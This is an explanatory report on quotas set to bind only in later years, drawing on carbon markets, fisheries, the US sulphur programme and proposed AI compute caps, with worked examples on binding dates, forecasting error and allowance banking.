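# Technology quotas that bind only years later and what they accomplish

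## What a quota that binds only later is

A quota, or cap, is a legal or agreed upper limit on the total amount of something that people may use, catch, emit or build. Many quotas restrict someone from the first day. When ministers set the catch for a depleted fish stock below last year's landings, for example, some boats stay in port. An anticipatory quota restricts nobody at first. Legislators set the limit well above present use, or delay its start by several years, expecting it to matter later. Governments have adopted such quotas for carbon emissions and fishing, and people who want to slow the development of AI now propose them for computing power. A limit that restricts nobody this year should meet less resistance than one that closes factories, and it gives firms time to adapt. The worry is that a politician can promise a distant limit at little political risk, and a successor can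 drop it once it begins to restrict people.

Suppose a country caps some activity at 100 units a year when present use is 80 units and growing by 10% a year. The *uncapped path* is what use would have been each year without the quota. *Headroom* is the gap between the quota and present use, 20 units at the start. The *binding date* is when the uncapped path first exceeds the quota, here in year 4. To enforce the quota, the government might issue 100 *allowances* a year, each permitting one unit of use. Holders can often buy and sell these allowances.

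| Year | Quota | Uncapped path | Use, if nobody reacts early | Headroom | Cut forced by the quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 88 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 106 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | 117 | 100 | 0 | 17 |

In practice, once people know that a quota is coming, nobody can observe the uncapped path, so analysts have to estimate it, and they will disagree about the growth rate. Firms may also react before year 4, by cutting early or by using more while they still can. The table leaves out banking, the saving of unused allowances for later years. With banking, the 35 spare units from years 1 to 3 would more than cover the excess of 23 units in years 4 and 5. A quota can also fall over time, so it can eventually bind even if emissions are not growing. The EU's emissions cap falls each year by a percentage of a fixed starting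 amount. The International Carbon Action Partnership's factsheet *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* puts this percentage, called the linear reduction factor, at 4.3% for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028.

### Emissions, fish and computing power

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 with power stations and heavy industry, is the best-documented emissions quota. EU legislators set the cap. The European Commission defines an allowance as the right to emit one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the yearly enforcement cycle. Each operator files an emissions report, checked by an accredited verifier, by 31 March and surrenders matching allowances by 30 September. An operator that falls short pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each excess tonne, and the authorities publish its name.

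Fisheries managers call their version a total allowable catch. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, defines it as a catch limit for one fishery, generally for a year or a season, usually in tonnes of live weight. According to the Council of the EU's *How fishing catch limits and quotas are set*, national ministers set the limits for EU stocks each year and split them between countries by historical shares, and each government then divides its part among its own boats and has to prevent overfishing. Stocks that cross borders need an agreement with neighbouring countries, which is not always reached. There was none on mackerel for 2026, so the EU used a provisional quota for six months, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree on fishing opportunities for 2026* (2025). Fishionary, a glossary of fisheries terms, describes managers closing a fishery for the rest of the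 season once the fleet reaches the limit. In fisheries, "quota" often means one country's or one boat's portion of the total, as in the UN food agency's definition reproduced in ESCWA's *Fishery Quota*, but this report always uses "quota" for the total and "share" for a portion of it.

Limits on AI compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, are much newer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why a government could enforce them. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres. Suppliers can withhold a physical chip far more easily than data or an algorithm. Compute is easy to count in operations (FLOP), chips or chip-hours. A handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips.

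One government attempt at such a quota was a January 2025 rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule gave countries allocations of advanced chips, measured in "total processing performance", the chips' combined computing speed. Officials would presume in favour of export licences until shipments to a country passed its allocation, then refuse them. The rule never took effect. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) dates the start of its withdrawal to 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply.

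More recent proposals belong to "pacing", the 2026 term for deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI systems. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, for example, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable, starting in January 2027 and checked through audited disclosures. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, and that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit shared with China might be unachievable.

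### Four cases that look alike

In any given year, four quite different situations can look the same from outside: a quota exists, and it forces nobody to cut.

The quota in the table is above present use, but use will grow to reach it. The extreme example is the catch limit for Antarctic krill, which for decades was far above what the fleets took.

A quota with a delayed start may be set far below present use, and restricts nobody yet only because it has not started. In 2023 the EU created a second emissions trading system, for fuel burned in buildings and road transport, and set its start for 2027. The American chip rule had a shorter delay of four months. Knowing the date in advance makes it easier to plan for the limit, and also easier to avoid it through an early rush of extra use, buying or catch before it starts.

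A quota can fail to bind even when the government intended it to. The EU lowered its cap for 2008 to 2012 to about 6.5% below the 2005 level, but then the financial crisis hit. Emissions fell 11.6% from 2008 to 2009. Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading* (2010) attributes the fall to the recession, cheap gas and, in some part, the carbon price itself. Spare allowances accumulated and kept the price down for the rest of the period.

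Finally, some quotas can never bind, because use would level off below them even without a cap. Examples are a catch limit larger than the fish stock and a generous cap on coal in a country that is already closing its coal plants. When such a quota is adopted, its legal text may not distinguish it from one that growth will eventually reach, so telling them apart depends on the forecast. An industry that wants a limit that won't constrain it and a government that wants to announce a limit without restricting anyone therefore both benefit from a high forecast of growth.

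A threshold is also easy to mistake for a quota. It is a level above which somebody acquires a duty, such as reporting. The EU emissions trading system has both. An airline that emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year may report with a simplified tool and skip separate verification. Above that level it has more paperwork, but it may still emit as much as it can buy allowances for. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, listing required reports of training compute separately from "compute caps", which would use physical limits on the networking between chips. Thresholds also tend to apply to a single operator or training run, so the total can grow without limit even if every firm stays below the threshold.

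Whether a limit works as a quota depends on what happens when it is crossed. The American chip allocations formally changed how officials reviewed licence applications above a set amount, which resembles a threshold. But the policy above that amount was refusal, so the allocations would have worked as quotas.

### Why compliance proves little

All but 68 of the 11,186 installations in the EU's carbon market surrendered enough allowances for 2007, and those 68 held less than 0.08% of all allowances, according to Agence Europe's *2007 verified emissions from EU ETS businesses up slightly* (2008). The price of an allowance fell to zero that year.

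EU governments set the first caps, for 2005 to 2007, from estimates because they had no reliable emissions data, and they issued too many allowances. Mondo Visione's *EU emissions trading* (2007) gives 2006 emissions as 2.03 billion tonnes against an average yearly allocation of 2.15 billion, a surplus of about 6%. That allocation includes reserves for auctions and new entrants. ETC/ACC (2007), a centre working for the EU's environment agency, compared emissions only with what installations had received and found a surplus of 60 million tonnes, or 3%. British installations emitted well above their allocation and French ones well below. In total, though, firms could comply by doing what they would have done anyway, so their compliance is no evidence that the cap changed anything.

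A surplus of allowances does not prove that the cap had no effect. According to Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned from the 2005-2007 trial phase*, traders did not know about the surplus until spring 2006, and allowances traded at about €30 before falling to less than 20 cents. At €30 a tonne, firms had good reason to cut emissions. When the Commission published its figures for 2006, it cited early academic research suggesting that emissions had fallen by several per cent in 2005. That cut is roughly as large as the surplus, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the cap would have been binding without the cut. Compliance can also be high when allowances are expensive. Shipping companies met more than 99% of their obligations on time for 2024, their first year in the system, according to Agence Europe's *Emissions from energy and industry sectors have fallen by 50% since 2005*, with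 allowances at about €65 by ICAP's figures.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, turned this point into a general argument about treaties. They were responding to what they call the managerial school, political scientists and lawyers including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. The managerialists had observed that states mostly keep their treaties with hardly any enforcement, and concluded that consultation and technical help work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues accept the observation but not the conclusion. They point out that states choose their treaties much as a school orchestra chooses its programme, and counting the wrong notes reveals little about the players unless one knows how hard the music was. They therefore want to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far states must depart from what they would have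 done without it. A quota's depth is the gap between the quota and the uncapped path.

By this measure they find many well-kept agreements shallow. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms treaty, cut the number of launchers but left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, close to what both sides had planned. They cite economists who found that the cuts countries agreed to in the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were largely ones they were already willing to make. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, by contrast, required a lot, and several signatories broke it, with Japan doing so systematically.

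Their model explains the pattern. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree on equal cuts. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so larger cuts need longer retaliation. Under their assumptions, two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain one above about 37%.

An anticipatory quota starts at the easy end of this scale and moves towards the hard end. In years 1 to 3 of the table, nobody gains by cheating. By year 5 users want 17 units more than the quota allows, and their compliance in the early years doesn't show how they will behave then. How strict the quota looks also depends on the baseline, and Downs and colleagues suggest comparing a treaty with either the position at signing or the earlier trend. The quota in the table looks empty against the position at signing, because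 it allows growth of 25%, but it requires a cut of about 15% from the trend by year 5.

Shallow agreements can deepen, and an easy first stage can build the registries and habits that a strict one needs. The EU's slack trial period, for example, produced the first verified emissions data, which the EU used to set the lower cap for 2008. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with undemanding agreements, but argue that where it deepened, in world trade and in European integration, enforcement grew with it. Members had authorised sanctions only once under the old trade regime, whereas the World Trade Organization made approval of retaliation nearly automatic. The EU likewise raised its carbon market penalty from €40 to €100 a tonne when it lowered the cap. A slack first period is therefore a reasonable way to start, provided that somebody strengthens enforcement before the binding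 date.

### Three claims to judge

Compliance cannot settle what an anticipatory quota accomplishes, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Most of the argument concerns three claims.

The most hopeful claim is that the quota changes investment before it binds. The claim would be supported if, while there was still headroom, firms facing the future limit invested differently from similar firms that did not, and if the difference was larger where the quota was stricter. It would be weakened if both groups invested alike, or if the main response was an early rush. A fall in economy-wide emissions proves little either way because it can have several causes, as the 2009 drop did.

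Another claim is that the quota draws lobbying before it binds. Evidence for this would be firms and governments fighting over shares, exemptions and the reference period (the past years whose use decides each holder's share) while allowances were still plentiful. The claim would fail if they stayed quiet until prices rose. The early years of the EU's system give the sceptics some support. Energy-intensive industries called for the system's abolition when allowances were expensive, and most of those calls stopped when the price collapsed.

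The last claim is that governments renegotiate the quota once it would hurt. Renegotiation means any change to a quota's level, date or rules after adoption, whether looser or tighter. If the claim is right, changes will loosen the quota and cluster around the binding date or a rise in price. A quota that stayed unchanged past its binding date would be evidence against the claim, as would one that governments tightened while it was not binding. The reason for a change is harder to establish than its date. A catch limit may rise because scientists have found more fish. The European Commission (2026) cited both relief for industry and alignment with the EU's 2040 climate target when it proposed to slow the fall of the emissions cap from 2031.

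The first and third claims also affect each other through credibility, meaning how likely those affected think the government is to keep the quota when it binds. Firms that expect a government to give way have little reason to invest, and if they don't invest, the quota costs more to keep when the date arrives.

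## Working out when the quota will bind

The binding date depends on the quota C, present use E, and g, the factor by which use would multiply each year without the quota. Growth of 2% a year means that g is 1.02, and a yearly doubling means that g is 2. After t years the uncapped path has reached E × g^t. Setting that equal to C and taking logarithms gives the wait:

years to binding = ln(C/E) / ln(g)

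where ln is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example (100 units against 80, growing by 10% a year), the formula gives 2.3 years after year 1.

Emissions and fish catches usually grow slowly, if at all. If a cap is 10% above present use and use grows by 2% a year, the cap binds after ln(1.1)/ln(1.02), or about 4.8 years. AI compute grows so much faster that a cap can be set much further above present use and still bind sooner. A cap at ten times present use binds after about 5.7 years if use grows 1.5-fold a year, after 2.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold, and after 1.7 years if it grows fourfold.

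Fourfold annual growth is realistic. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You found that the AI company Anthropic was quadrupling its spending on compute each year and its rival OpenAI was tripling its own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Operations probably grow faster than spending, since a dollar buys more computing each year. For growth in all AI compute, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined two annual rates, 6.3-fold from records of past training runs and 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre building. They gave the lower rate three times the weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1-fold. A cap at ten times present use would bind after 1.25 years at the higher of the two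 original rates and after 1.9 years at the lower.

Many caps also fall over time. If the cap shrinks by a fraction d each year, the formula's denominator becomes ln(g) − ln(1 − d), because the falling cap also narrows the gap. With the same 10% headroom, 2% growth and a cap falling by 2.5% a year, the wait drops from 4.8 years to 2.1. Such a cap can bind even if use is flat (after 3.8 years) or falling by 1% a year (after 6.2 years). It never binds if use falls faster than the cap.

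The EU's cap falls towards zero by the same amount each year. If use is flat, the number of years until the cap binds is the headroom divided by the yearly cut. For example, ten units of headroom and a yearly cut of 4.3 units give 2.3 years. If use is growing, there is no neat formula, and one has to compare the cap with use year by year. A cap that reaches zero will eventually bind unless the activity disappears first.

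### How far a small error moves the date

The table applies the formula to a fixed cap.

| Cap | Yearly growth in use | Years to binding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above present use | none | never |
| 10% above present use | 0.5% | 19.1 |
| 10% above present use | 1% | 9.6 |
| 10% above present use | 2% | 4.8 |
| 10% above present use | 3% | 3.2 |
| 10 times present use | 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| 10 times present use | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
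| 10 times present use | 4-fold | 1.7 |

When growth is slow, the wait until the quota binds is roughly the headroom divided by the growth rate, so the wait doubles if growth is forecast at 2% and turns out to be 1%. With headroom of about 10%, that one-point error, which forecasters would normally consider small, delays the date by nearly five years. If growth turns out to be zero, the quota never binds.

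For compute, an error of one percentage point in the annual growth rate hardly matters, but forecasters disagree by far more than that. Doubling a cap delays the binding date by ln(2)/ln(g) years, where g is the annual growth factor. The delay is 35 years at 2% annual growth, but if compute grows fourfold each year, a legislature that doubles the cap to be on the safe side adds only six months.

### The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative

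A group of north-eastern US states reached the bottom of this range. Their Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative was the country's first mandatory cap-and-trade programme for greenhouse gases. It covers only carbon dioxide from power plants of at least 25 megawatts, about 168 facilities in nine states (Ramseur 2014, *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*).

The states agreed on the first cap in December 2005, three years before it took effect. They expected emissions to rise gradually, so they set the cap slightly above what their plants had emitted in the early 2000s and planned to hold it level until 2014 before lowering it. If the forecast had been right, the cap would have begun to bind within a few years of taking effect.

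Instead, natural gas prices began to fall as early as 2007, and generators switched from coal to gas, which emits much less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. The recession also reduced demand for power. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2014) found that emissions from 2009 to 2013 were about 35% below the cumulative cap, mainly because gas was cheap. In 2012 the nine states emitted about 91 million short tons (a short ton is about 907 kg) under a cap of 165 million. If emissions had then grown by 1% a year, a cap fixed at 165 million would have started to bind about sixty years later.

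The states held their first allowance auction in 2008, and by mid-2010 allowances sold at or near the price floor, the lowest bid that the auctions accept. They stayed there for more than two years, according to a separate article by the U.S. Energy Information Administration, which calls the original targets "non-binding". The floor kept the price from falling to zero, as the EU's allowance price had in its first trading period. Power plants therefore kept paying a small charge on every ton, but the floor, not the cap, set that charge.

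In February 2013 the states announced that they would cut the 2014 cap by 45%, to 91 million tons. UPI's *U.S. multi-state group to lower emissions* (2013) reported the official projection that allowances would cost $4 in 2014 and $10 by 2020. The market reacted well before the new cap took effect. Power-plant operators had been buying 90 to 100% of the allowances at auction, but soon after the announcement investors began bidding as much as four times the going price, according to NHPR's *Carbon prices fall for the first time in a year* (2014). The first auction under the new cap, in March 2014, cleared at $4, the highest price since the programme began, according to Breaking Energy's *RGGI releases results of first carbon auction under new cap* (2014). By September the price was $4.88, and investors' share of purchases had dropped from 55% to 20%.

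The price forecast for 2014 was thus quite accurate, while the forecast behind the original cap had been far off. One reason is that the later forecast looked one year ahead and the earlier one looked four to nine. Another is that the states set the new cap at about the latest measured emissions instead of guessing at growth. They also had it fall by 2.5% a year, so it would bind soon unless emissions fell as well.

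Plants emitted 83.2 million tons in 2015, when the cap was 88.7 million, according to the Acadia Center (2016), an environmental group. Emissions had fallen by about 3% a year since 2012, slightly faster than the cap was due to fall. But the new cap was not necessarily as loose as the old one. The states were temporarily lowering it further to offset allowances that firms had saved (RGGI 2015), so the supply of new allowances was smaller than the headline cap. An allowance that a firm can save is worth something today if the firm expects to need it later, so the 2014 price reflects traders' views about future scarcity more than whether the cap restricted anyone that year.

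The episode also counts against the claim that governments change a quota only to loosen it. The states tightened the cap from 165 million tons to 91 million, though this was fairly painless because it removed only allowances that the plants were not using.

### When the unit drifts from what one cares about

RGGI's planners got the growth rate wrong, but they were counting the right thing, because a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 will warm the climate about as much as one emitted in 2010. People want to limit compute because of what AI models can do, but the relationship between the two changes over time, as better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

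Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability equals k × log(training compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

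Depending on the family used for k, and allowing for statistical error, the yearly factor could be anything from 1 to 50. The highest estimates come from LLaMA 3.1, the family Ho and colleagues trust least. Another difficulty, discussed in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), is that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In one of Davidson's invented examples, a technique saves 10% at a small scale and gives a fourfold gain at a scale 100,000 times larger. If a quota stopped training runs from growing, developers would probably get less out of new algorithms than the sixfold figure suggests, because that figure comes from years in which runs were growing.

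Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. A model that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2024 would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 3 × 10^24 a year after that. Effective compute, meaning operations adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor of 6g each year, where g is the yearly growth factor for operations alone. If g is 4, the cap at ten times present use binds after 20 months, but within nine months developers could build models that would have needed ten times present compute when legislators adopted the cap. To hold capability constant, legislators would have to lower the cap by 83% a year, compared with 2.5% for RGGI.

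A compute cap would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. On these central estimates, freezing the size of the largest training runs would remove a little under half of yearly progress, but the estimates are uncertain enough that it could remove most of it or very little.

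Two laws already use compute thresholds, which are not quotas but whose unit drifts in the same way. The EU AI Act imposes extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, because it treats these models as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. According to a summary in the National Law Review, anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when deploying a frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

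Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a "frontier model." Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a forum post, backslashN's Shortform (2026). A reply to the post points out that the largest models may have used more. But even with all stages of training counted, a company could release one of the best models in the world without it being a "frontier model" in California. The definition of a frontier developer is more likely to cover such a company, because it requires only one training run above the threshold.

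One response is to change the unit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so a limit on loss would cover both. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so a company could improve its models a good deal without approaching the limit.

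### Forecasts of how many models would cross the line

A forecast of when AI training runs would cross a compute threshold was also slightly off. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* calculated that the largest runs would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if they kept growing fourfold a year. The first model Epoch estimated to be above that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Growth had not been smooth: in Epoch's data, the largest run fell from 5 × 10^25 operations in 2023 (Google's Gemini Ultra) to 3.8 × 10^25 in 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4o).

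Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold by projecting the total compute available, assigning part of it to training, and dividing that part among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI counted 24. For the end of 2026 they expected 77 models above 10^25 (90% interval 51 to 119) and 24 above 10^26 (12 to 38). When they published in April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

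Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^26 were too high, since Anthropic, one of the leading developers, kept most of its 2026 models below that threshold. If so, neither forecast anticipated the reason. Epoch's conservative scenario assumes that AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, but Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling and its models kept improving.

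Scoring the forecasts properly is hard because developers rarely publish training compute. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. For its list of 33 models above 10^25, Epoch AI estimated the compute of undocumented models from their benchmark performance. That method will tend to overcount when algorithms improve, since a model that does well on little compute looks like one that used a lot.

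These forecasts give regulators a reason to raise a fixed compute line, because growth in compute brings more models over it every year, and a reason to lower it, because algorithmic progress lets equally capable models stay under it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028. The EU's AI Office can move its line in either direction. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year and report to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Reviewers must consider, among other factors, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.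 Compute does well on the first criterion and, judging by the trouble Epoch has had, rather badly on the second.

### A level, an index or a date

Someone drafting an anticipatory quota has to decide which quantity to pin down, and whichever it is, the forecasting error ends up somewhere else.

A quota set at a fixed level limits the total but leaves open when it will bind. This suits carbon dioxide, where the total is what matters, as long as someone checks the level against measured use before the quota is expected to bind. The states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) did this after four years. A compute quota would need checking much more often, because the same number of operations produces more capability over time.

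An indexed level moves with something measurable. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, which makes the regulator's workload predictable. But if the cap grows by a factor c each year, the denominator of the formula becomes ln(g) − ln(c), and when c is as large as g the cap never binds. Larsen and Dean propose a partial index of this kind, a 15% limit on the share of a company's compute that goes into more capable models. It would bind any company above 15% when it starts, but if the company's total compute quadruples, so does the permitted amount. An index could also lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, but the yearly factor is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1 to 50, which gives drafters little basis for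 choosing a number to write into a law.

The remaining option is to fix a date and freeze use at whatever level it has reached by then. Suppose a compute cap were instead set in advance at ten times present use, to start in three years. If use grows 1.5-fold a year, it will have reached 3.4 times its present level, and the cap will restrict nobody. At 2.5-fold growth the cap forces a cut of 36%, and at fourfold growth a cut of 84%, which no government is likely to impose overnight. A freeze avoids both outcomes and binds at once in all three cases, at 3.4, 15.6 or 64 times present use, but it also gives every company three years to raise that level as much as it can.

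## Deciding whether unused allowances can be saved

A quota set above current use leaves some allowances unused in its first years, and its drafters have to decide whether holders can save them. If unused allowances expire, a firm gains nothing by cutting its use before the quota binds, because it can't do anything with the allowances it frees. If holders can bank them for later years, spare allowances have value as soon as people expect a shortage, so the quota can change what firms do from the day it starts.

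Suppose uncapped use is 100 units in each of two periods, and the government issues 110 allowances for the first period and 70 for the second. The first unit cut costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Firms will pay up to the cost of the last unit cut for an allowance, so the price of an allowance equals the number of units cut.

Without banking, firms cut nothing in the first period. The price is zero and ten allowances expire. In the second period they must cut 30 units, and the price rises to 30. With banking, firms have 180 allowances for 200 units of use, so they must cut 20 units over the two periods. The cheapest way is to cut 10 in each. If they planned to cut 5 now and 15 later, a firm could save money by cutting a sixth unit now for 6 instead of a fifteenth later for 15. The price is therefore 10 in both periods, even though the first period's quota is above uncapped use. Firms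 carry 20 allowances forward, ten that were already spare and ten from the early cuts.

| | No banking | Banking, no interest | Banking, 50% interest between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut (and price) in period 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Cut (and price) in period 2 | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Allowances carried forward | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Total use | 170 | 180 | 180 |
| Total cost of cutting, ignoring interest | 465 | 110 | 114 |

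Banking brings cuts forward and makes them much cheaper, but it also raises total use from 170 to 180, because firms eventually use the ten allowances of early headroom that would otherwise have expired. With caps of 100 and 70, which leave no headroom, banking would change only the timing of use, and the total would stay at 170. A government that wants the early cuts without the extra use can lower later caps by the amount of the headroom. Caps of 110 and 60 would lead firms to cut 15 units in each period and keep total use at 170. The states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative made a similar adjustment when they lowered their cap to offset saved allowances.

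Banking can also make a quota weaker. If the second cap were 95, the two caps would add up to 205 allowances for 200 units of use. Firms could cover the second-period shortage with allowances left over from the first, and the allowance price would be zero in both periods. Without banking, they would have to cut five units in the second period. So banking makes a slack quota matter today only if the later shortage is bigger than the early surplus. In the first example in this report, the quota binds in year 4, but if nobody cut early, the allowances left over from the first three years would last until year 6.

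### Why the price rises at the interest rate

The last column of the table adds interest, which makes a cost paid later lighter than the same cost paid now. Let r be the interest rate between the periods, and p1 and p2 the two prices. If p2 were higher than p1 × (1 + r), anyone could borrow money, buy an allowance now, sell it later and still have a profit after repaying the loan. People would keep buying until p1 had risen enough to remove the profit. If p2 were lower than p1 × (1 + r), holders of saved allowances would do better to sell them now and lend out the money, which would push p1 down. As long as somebody is holding saved allowances, then, the expected prices satisfy

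p2 = p1 × (1 + r)

In the example, the price equals the number of units cut, so the second cut must be (1 + r) times the first, and the two must add up to 20. An interest rate of 50% between the periods, about 4% a year for ten years, gives cuts of 8 and 12. The economist Harold Hotelling derived the same rule in 1931 for the price of minerals in the ground, which their owner can also sell now or keep.

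Over T years the rule becomes

price today = price in year T / (1 + r)^T

If traders expect a quota to produce a price of $100 in ten years, an allowance is worth about $68 today at 4% interest and $39 at 10%. Doubts that the government will keep the quota also lower the price. If traders give the quota an even chance of surviving and expect allowances to be worthless otherwise, the $68 becomes $34. Today's price therefore reflects the quota's credibility, but an observer who sees only a low price can't tell whether traders doubt the quota or expect little scarcity.

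The rule no longer holds once the saved allowances run out. From then on, each year's cap and demand set the price, which may rise at less than the interest rate. In that case, firms would want to borrow by using next year's allowances this year. Regulators rarely allow this because they fear that firms will put off cuts and then fail to repay.

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The best evidence on saving allowances, known as banking, comes from the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Phase I, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. Phase II began in 2000 and put about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Firms could save unused allowances without limit but could not borrow from future years.

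Firms received 38.1 million allowances for Phase I and saved 11.65 million of them, or 30%, according to Ellerman and Montero (2005) in *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking*. They estimate that these plants would have emitted 48 million tons over the five years without the programme. The Phase I cap therefore required the plants to cut about 10 million tons, but they cut about 21 million. Roughly half of the actual reduction was preparation for a stricter cap that had not yet started.

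Phase I required some cuts from the first year. An earlier version of the study, *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, also by Ellerman and Montero, shows what would have happened if it had required none. In their model of cost-minimising firms, they lowered the starting level of uncapped emissions by 20%, which put it below the Phase I cap. The 1995 allowance price halved, from $107 to $54 a ton. Firms still saved about 2.1 million allowances that year, and emissions stayed at about 5.5 million tons, with every cut made to prepare for Phase II. The result depends partly on the design of the programme. Plants covered by Phase I produced 57% of uncapped emissions but accounted for 83% of the cuts that firms eventually made, so it made sense to do much of the cutting there. Ellerman and Montero warn that forecasting errors may have larger effects in other programmes.

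Whether real firms followed the price rule is harder to establish. Forecasts of the Phase I savings had ranged from 2 to 15 million allowances. The actual total matched a model in which interest was 4% a year after inflation and uncapped emissions grew by 0.65% a year, both reasonable guesses for the mid-1990s. But several other pairs of values would fit about as well, so this test is fairly easy to pass. The model also fit less well from 2000 to 2002. Given actual interest rates, it predicted that firms would use 1.71, 1.43 and 1.21 million saved allowances in those three years, but they used 1.25, 1.06 and 0.90 million. Ellerman and Montero suggest that firms had come to expect higher emissions, or had noticed proposals in Congress to lower the cap by about two-thirds. Either would be a good reason to keep allowances, but nobody observed these expectations directly.

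Cheaper rail freight caused part of the fall in sulphur emissions. In the late 1970s and early 1980s Congress let railways set their own freight rates, and the cost of shipping low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants switched to this coal before they had any allowances to save. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, credit the railways with about a third of the emission cuts in the programme's early years and the programme with the other two-thirds. Ellerman and Montero's baseline already accounts for much of the railways' effect, because it holds each plant's emission rate at its 1993 level. Cheaper coal also lowered the price of allowances. Before the programme began, analysts had expected a price of about $250 a ton in Phase I, but it fell below $70 in early 1996, after the first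 reports showed lower emissions than expected. According to *Sulfur Dioxide Control* (2000), cheaper coal and better techniques had more than halved the cost of cutting another ton since 1985 for plants that used low-sulphur coal.

### What the courts did to the saved allowances

Between 2002 and 2012 the government's attempts to tighten the sulphur cap destroyed the allowance market. In early 2002 President George W. Bush asked Congress for a much lower cap. The price of allowances hardly moved, which Schmalensee and Stavins take as a sign that traders expected the bill to fail, as it did in 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then tried to lower the cap by regulation. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule required plants in many eastern states to surrender extra allowances for each ton they emitted, which effectively cut the cap by two-thirds in two steps from 2010. Firms could carry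 their old allowances into the new system.

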